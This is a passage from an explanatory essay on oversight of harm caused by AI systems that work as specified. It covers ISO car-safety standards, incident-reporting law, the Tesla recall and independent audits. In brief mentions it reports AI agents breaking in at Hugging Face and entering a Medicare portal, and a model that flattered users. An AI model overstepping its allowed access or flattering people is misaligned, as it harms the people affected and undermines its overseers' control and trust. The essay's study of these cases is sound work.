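Business groups object that heavy liability turns manufacturers into insurers and discourages new safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls it an "innovation tax" and suggests that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance at all. The objection has some merit. If a system prevents ten deaths and contributes to one, strict liability makes the company pay for the one death without crediting it for the ten it prevented. The company can recover some of that benefit by charging more for a safer car, but not from the bystanders whose lives the car saves. The objection is strongest against large punitive damages, which can far exceed the harm, and weaker against compensation, because without it people like Angulo would bear the cost of technology that benefits others.

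No-fault funds have the opposite weakness. If every company pays the same levy, a careless one saves money by leaving its design alone. Levies that rise with a company's injury record would help, but new products have no record. A fund also gives injured people less reason to search for evidence, so under one, the crash data in *Benavides* might never have become public.

Under strict liability or a fund, injured people still have to show what caused their injury. That is fairly easy when a car hits someone. A patient whom the health-care algorithm passed over would have to show that extra care would have prevented a particular illness, and most could not.

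## Whether harm from the specification needs different oversight

The jury in *Benavides* judged Autopilot's design only after a woman had died. Regulators can try to catch a bad design sooner, but many of their rules are written for malfunctions. The car industry has one engineering standard for systems that malfunction and another for systems that are dangerous even when they work as intended.

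### Two standards for cars

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes both standards, and companies follow them voluntarily. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as an airbag that inflates by itself. Engineers score each hazard for how badly it could injure someone (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where that could happen (up to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to control (up to 3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that turns these scores into a safety class. In effect, the table adds the three scores. A total of 10 gives class D, the strictest, and each point less lowers the class by one, down to A at 7. A hazard that scores below 7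 gets no safety class and needs only ordinary quality management.

This procedure has a gap. ISO (2022) acknowledges in the introduction to another standard, ISO 21448, that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption is wrong. A car may have an *insufficiency of specification*, for example if nobody specified a safe following distance for its cruise control. Or it may have a *performance insufficiency*, such as a radar with too short a range. Either can have no effect until a *triggering condition* activates it, such as a road sign that the emergency braking system mistakes for a car ahead.

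In the Uber crash in Tempe, the system discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, which was a flaw in its specification, and failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, which was mostly a limit on its performance. ISO 21448 covers more than harm from the specification, because it also covers systems that fall short of a good specification because the technology is not good enough.

ISO 21448 also covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee. In one of its examples, which closely resembles George McGee's crash, a driver in a town switches on a system meant for highways, and the car does not react to a stop sign. ISO calls this misuse whether or not the car could have prevented it, but still expects developers to plan for it.

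### Known and unknown dangers

ISO 21448 sorts driving situations into four areas. The examples here are invented:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Following a car on a dry motorway | Low sun that blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | A strange vehicle that the car would handle well | A reflection nobody has thought of that hides a cyclist |

The aim is to leave as few hazardous situations as possible. Engineers can reproduce a known hazard in a test, then improve the system, restrict where it operates, or have it hand control back to the driver. They cannot write a test for a situation nobody has thought of, so they search for such situations with long drives and simulations. Once they find one, they can treat it like any other known hazard.

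Some unknown hazards will always remain. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that developers must show that the risk from them is below a preset limit. Suppose the limit is one dangerous manoeuvre per million kilometres. If dangerous manoeuvres occurred at random at that rate, the chance of driving three million kilometres without one would be about 5 percent. A developer whose test vehicles drive that far without one can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below the limit. This holds only if the test roads resemble the roads customers will use and the software stays the same.

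*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes this approach as "allows but manages" the limits of machine learning, because it accepts that a system will meet situations missing from its training data. But the approach works only if somebody recognizes dangerous behaviour on seeing it, so long testing is better at finding unknown situations than unknown kinds of harm. A car that brakes for no reason is easy to spot in the records of a test drive, whereas the health-care algorithm's bias was not easy to see because its cost predictions were accurate.

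In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary standard for AI in cars. According to ISO (2024), it covers poor outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components, so it does not separate malfunctions from other shortcomings. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that developers must create artificial edge cases to look for gaps in their data and models, but that ISO does not specify how.

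### What counts as a reportable incident

Laws on reporting accidents also have to define what went wrong, and the wording matters a great deal, as a hypothetical case shows. A program decides the order in which an emergency department treats patients, and its makers specified that it should minimize the average wait. One evening, the department has six patients and one doctor. Five patients have cuts and sprains that take 10 minutes each to treat. The sixth is bleeding internally and needs two hours.

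The average wait is 25 minutes if the doctor treats the quick cases first and 117 minutes if the bleeding patient goes first. The program therefore puts the bleeding patient last, and as more people with sprains arrive, it puts them ahead of her too. She dies after six hours, although the program has not malfunctioned and the average wait is as short as its makers promised.

If American law treats the program as a medical device, the manufacturer must report the death even if the program did not malfunction. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended", but it also requires manufacturers to report any death to which a device may have contributed, including through inadequate design.

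Suppose a nurse notices the patient after an hour and the patient recovers fully. When nobody dies or is seriously injured, a manufacturer has to report only a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The program did not malfunction, unless the manufacturer had marketed it as putting urgent patients first. A near miss caused by a broken part would reach the regulator, but this one probably would not, even though the program would make the same choice the next evening.

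The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to death, serious damage to health or certain other harms. The Act does not define "incident", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or documented. The program put the slowest case last because its makers' objective required it, so its provider could argue that there was no deviation to report.

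The provider might still lose that argument. The Commission warns against drawing a strict line between incidents and malfunctions, and it gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of either. It also expects reports about recruitment software that excludes people by sex or ethnicity, though such software may have learned the patterns in its training data correctly. The examples are broader than the definition, so a company can choose whichever suits it.

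The duty may also have little effect for now. It is in the AI Act's *Article 73*, which has a start date of 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If the EU classed the emergency program as a medical device, the provider would report the death under medical-device rules instead.

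Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. If the event could have led to harm but did not, it is an AI hazard. The OECD's definition covers harm from systems that work as specified as well as from those that malfunction, but it does not oblige anyone to report.

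Two state laws signed in 2025 require AI developers to report serious incidents, but neither would cover a single patient harmed by waiting too long for care. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September, applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must report incidents such as a loss of control that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December, also targets very large harms and gives developers 72 hours to report.

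| Rule or definition | The patient dies | The nurse notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | Reportable | Probably not reportable |
| EU AI Act with the draft guidance | Open to argument | Not reportable |
| OECD | AI incident | AI hazard |
| California and New York laws | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The Commission says it wants to follow the OECD wherever possible. Replacing "deviation" with the OECD's "development, use or malfunction" would remove most of the doubt about the patient's death. The change would not cover near misses, because the Act itself requires harm.

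### A recall with no broken part

American car regulators can act without waiting for a malfunction. The test under federal law is whether a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk because of its "design, construction, or performance", so a design can fail even when every car is built as planned.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021, after Teslas using driver assistance hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents. The stated defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing automatic steering. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall.

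Tesla sent the cars a software update that made warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver's attention, especially away from highways and near traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose automatic steering. But Tesla did not block the system on roads it was not meant for.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes and finding at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. On the same day it opened another into whether the update was adequate. Owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse their choice, and cars that had received it were still crashing. By May the agency had identified 20 such crashes. That number alone does not show that the update failed, because nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without it.

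The recall shows that a regulator can act against a specification without a special legal category. It also shows why such cases are hard to resolve. A manufacturer can replace a broken part, and everyone can check that the new one works. In this case, however, NHTSA and Tesla disagreed about how far a car should protect drivers from their own inattention, and Tesla, which had chosen the original design, also proposed the remedy.

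### The case for separate oversight

A system with a bad specification can pass every test, as the emergency program would. Ordinary validation is meant to catch this, but people often validate against the same mistaken assumption, as the outside evaluators of the health-care algorithm did in 2016. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organizations reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for flaws in a plan. Such people would be more useful if their job included questioning the objective.

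Malfunctions are also usually easier to notice than harm from the specification. When software crashes or a sensor stops working, somebody usually sees an error message. When a system meets a bad objective, its makers see good results, such as a falling average wait or a rising share of thumbs-up ratings. But a sensor can go wrong gradually without anyone noticing, and systems working as specified can cause obvious harm, as in the flash crash. Either kind of harm is more likely to be noticed if somebody measures it independently of the objective.

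The argument about who chooses the objective is the hardest to answer. After a malfunction, the maker, the user and the injured person usually agree that the system should have behaved differently, but they may disagree about what its objective should be. A hospital's managers may be pleased with a shorter average wait, while the patients harmed by it never had a chance to object. Even under ISO 21448, this is more than a technical question. The standard defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts", and in practice the developer often decides what those concepts are.

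Regulators can reasonably act for people who aren't consulted about a design, as they do for pedestrians when cars' brakes are designed, if they examine the design before anyone uses it. But New York's regulators questioned the health-care algorithm's target only after outside researchers had published their study.

### Tools for finding a bad specification

The simplest tool is a review of the objective before anyone uses the system. Reviewers can ask who would be worse off if the system met its objective perfectly. For the emergency program, that is anyone who needs long treatment, which reviewers could discover by working through six hypothetical patients on paper. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar exercise called a *pre-mortem*, in which staff assume that a system will fail and work out which decisions could plausibly lead to that failure. They also want companies to record safety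 objections and answer them in writing. OpenAI would then at least have had to answer the testers who sensed something wrong with GPT-4o.

A review depends on the reviewers' imagination, so some engineers prefer System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's STAMP. For the emergency program, an analyst would ask when it is unsafe to move a patient down the list. It is unsafe if the patient is getting worse, and the program has no information about that. The analysis therefore leads to two requirements missing from the specification: a nurse must re-examine waiting patients at fixed intervals, and nobody may wait beyond a set limit without a doctor's approval.

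Researchers have begun to try such methods on AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario about controlling an AI agent that might act against its developer. He found possible causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. Because he worked from a written scenario, the trial did not test whether using STPA makes systems safer.

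Abbaspour and colleagues, of the chip company Qualcomm, used other methods to analyse a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the software misjudges whether a road is suitable, the driver may let go where the car needs steering. When they analysed this as a malfunction under ISO 26262, they gave the hazard no safety class because the driver is still responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard needed further assessment because it could cause severe injury and was not easy to control. They assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not measure it, so the example shows how one analysis can miss a hazard but not how often that happens.

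The reasoning behind the missing safety class is also questionable because it relies on the driver to catch the software's mistakes, as Uber relied on Rafaela Vasquez.

No analysis done beforehand will find everything, so developers also need to monitor outcomes. In 2022, ISO added a chapter to ISO 21448 that requires companies to keep looking for hazards after customers start using a system. Developers have to measure something other than the objective the system was given. A hospital that uses the emergency program should count deaths and emergency operations among waiting patients, not just average waits. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health-care algorithm by checking its results against a measure other than its objective.

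When monitoring or an accident reveals harm, someone has to find out why, and the public now relies mostly on journalists to do it. For *When AI Fails, What's Next*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases, with one news article representing each entry. They could classify how organizations and others reportedly responded, but could not tell whether the responses were carried out or worked. They also regard a company's denial as itself a safety problem, because it delays information that regulators and courts need.

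Barkett and colleagues propose an AI counterpart to the NTSB, whose investigators are independent of both the industry and its regulator and publish their findings in full. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes private auditors who would see confidential material such as training processes and records of decisions, interview staff, and carry out extra reviews after serious incidents. Such access could settle whether OpenAI's agent malfunctioned when it entered the Medicare portal.

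Independent investigators will not necessarily look at the specification. The NTSB described Uber's failings in detail and still named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. That comparison might have found nothing wrong with the health-care algorithm, because the whole industry was predicting cost. They also suggest that auditors choose their own measures rather than only check those the company has picked, which is more promising. They concede that the two most thorough of their four levels of audit are not yet feasible.

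### The case against separating the two

Separate rules for harm from the specification would need a boundary between it and harm from malfunction, and for learned systems that boundary is often unclear. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) says that the standard assumes a complete specification, whereas a set of training examples is always incomplete. It asks what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian would be. If nobody can write one, there is no way to tell whether a missed pedestrian is a malfunction. ISO acknowledges that the shortcomings covered by ISO 21448 could be interpreted as systematic faults, which belong under ISO 26262. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), both standards already deal with components that are not good enough for their task.

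Supporters of separate oversight can reply that an unclear boundary matters only if each case has to fall on one side of it. Carmakers apply both standards to the same car. Similarly, OpenAI could have checked both whether its April 2025 model followed the published rule against flattery and whether the training reward was good, without first deciding which had failed.

Separate categories would also give companies a reason to argue for the lighter one. A company would say that its product had worked as designed, as UnitedHealth did, if malfunctions brought stricter duties, and would blame a malfunction if bad specifications did. A similar problem can arise without bad faith. Abbaspour and colleagues report that many people in the car industry believe a component without a safety class under ISO 26262 is irrelevant to safety, and leave it out of the other analysis as well.

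Letting an outside body choose the category would reduce the problem, but that body would need information that only the company has, and arguments over the category could delay repairs. A safer rule would bar anyone from using the result of one analysis as a reason to skip the other.

The alternative is a single regime that starts from harm, whatever the cause. American medical-device rules already take this approach after a death, and the OECD's definition takes it throughout. Officials would not need to know what went wrong before receiving a report, when they know least. A single regime seems practical because engineers use STPA to look for malfunctions and bad specifications in the same analysis.

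A regime based on harm, however, works only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to the system. When the health-care algorithm passed over a patient, there was no event for her or her doctor to report. Supporters of a single regime can answer that regulators could require every company whose system affects many people to compare how different groups fare. That would work, but supporters would be conceding that harm from a specification needs a tool that harm from a broken part often does not.

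The two positions are therefore compatible on most practical points. Reporting works better with a single trigger, because the person filing the report seldom knows the cause and should not benefit from guessing. Prevention needs the additional checks, because repairing every malfunction would have left the emergency program unchanged. The remaining disagreement is about effort, since reviewing the objective of every spam filter would waste work that is needed more at hospitals and carmakers. Regulators could limit the duty to systems that can seriously injure people or decide what care, money or work people receive. The duty to review would then depend on how a system can affect people, regardless of how the company later classifies the fault.
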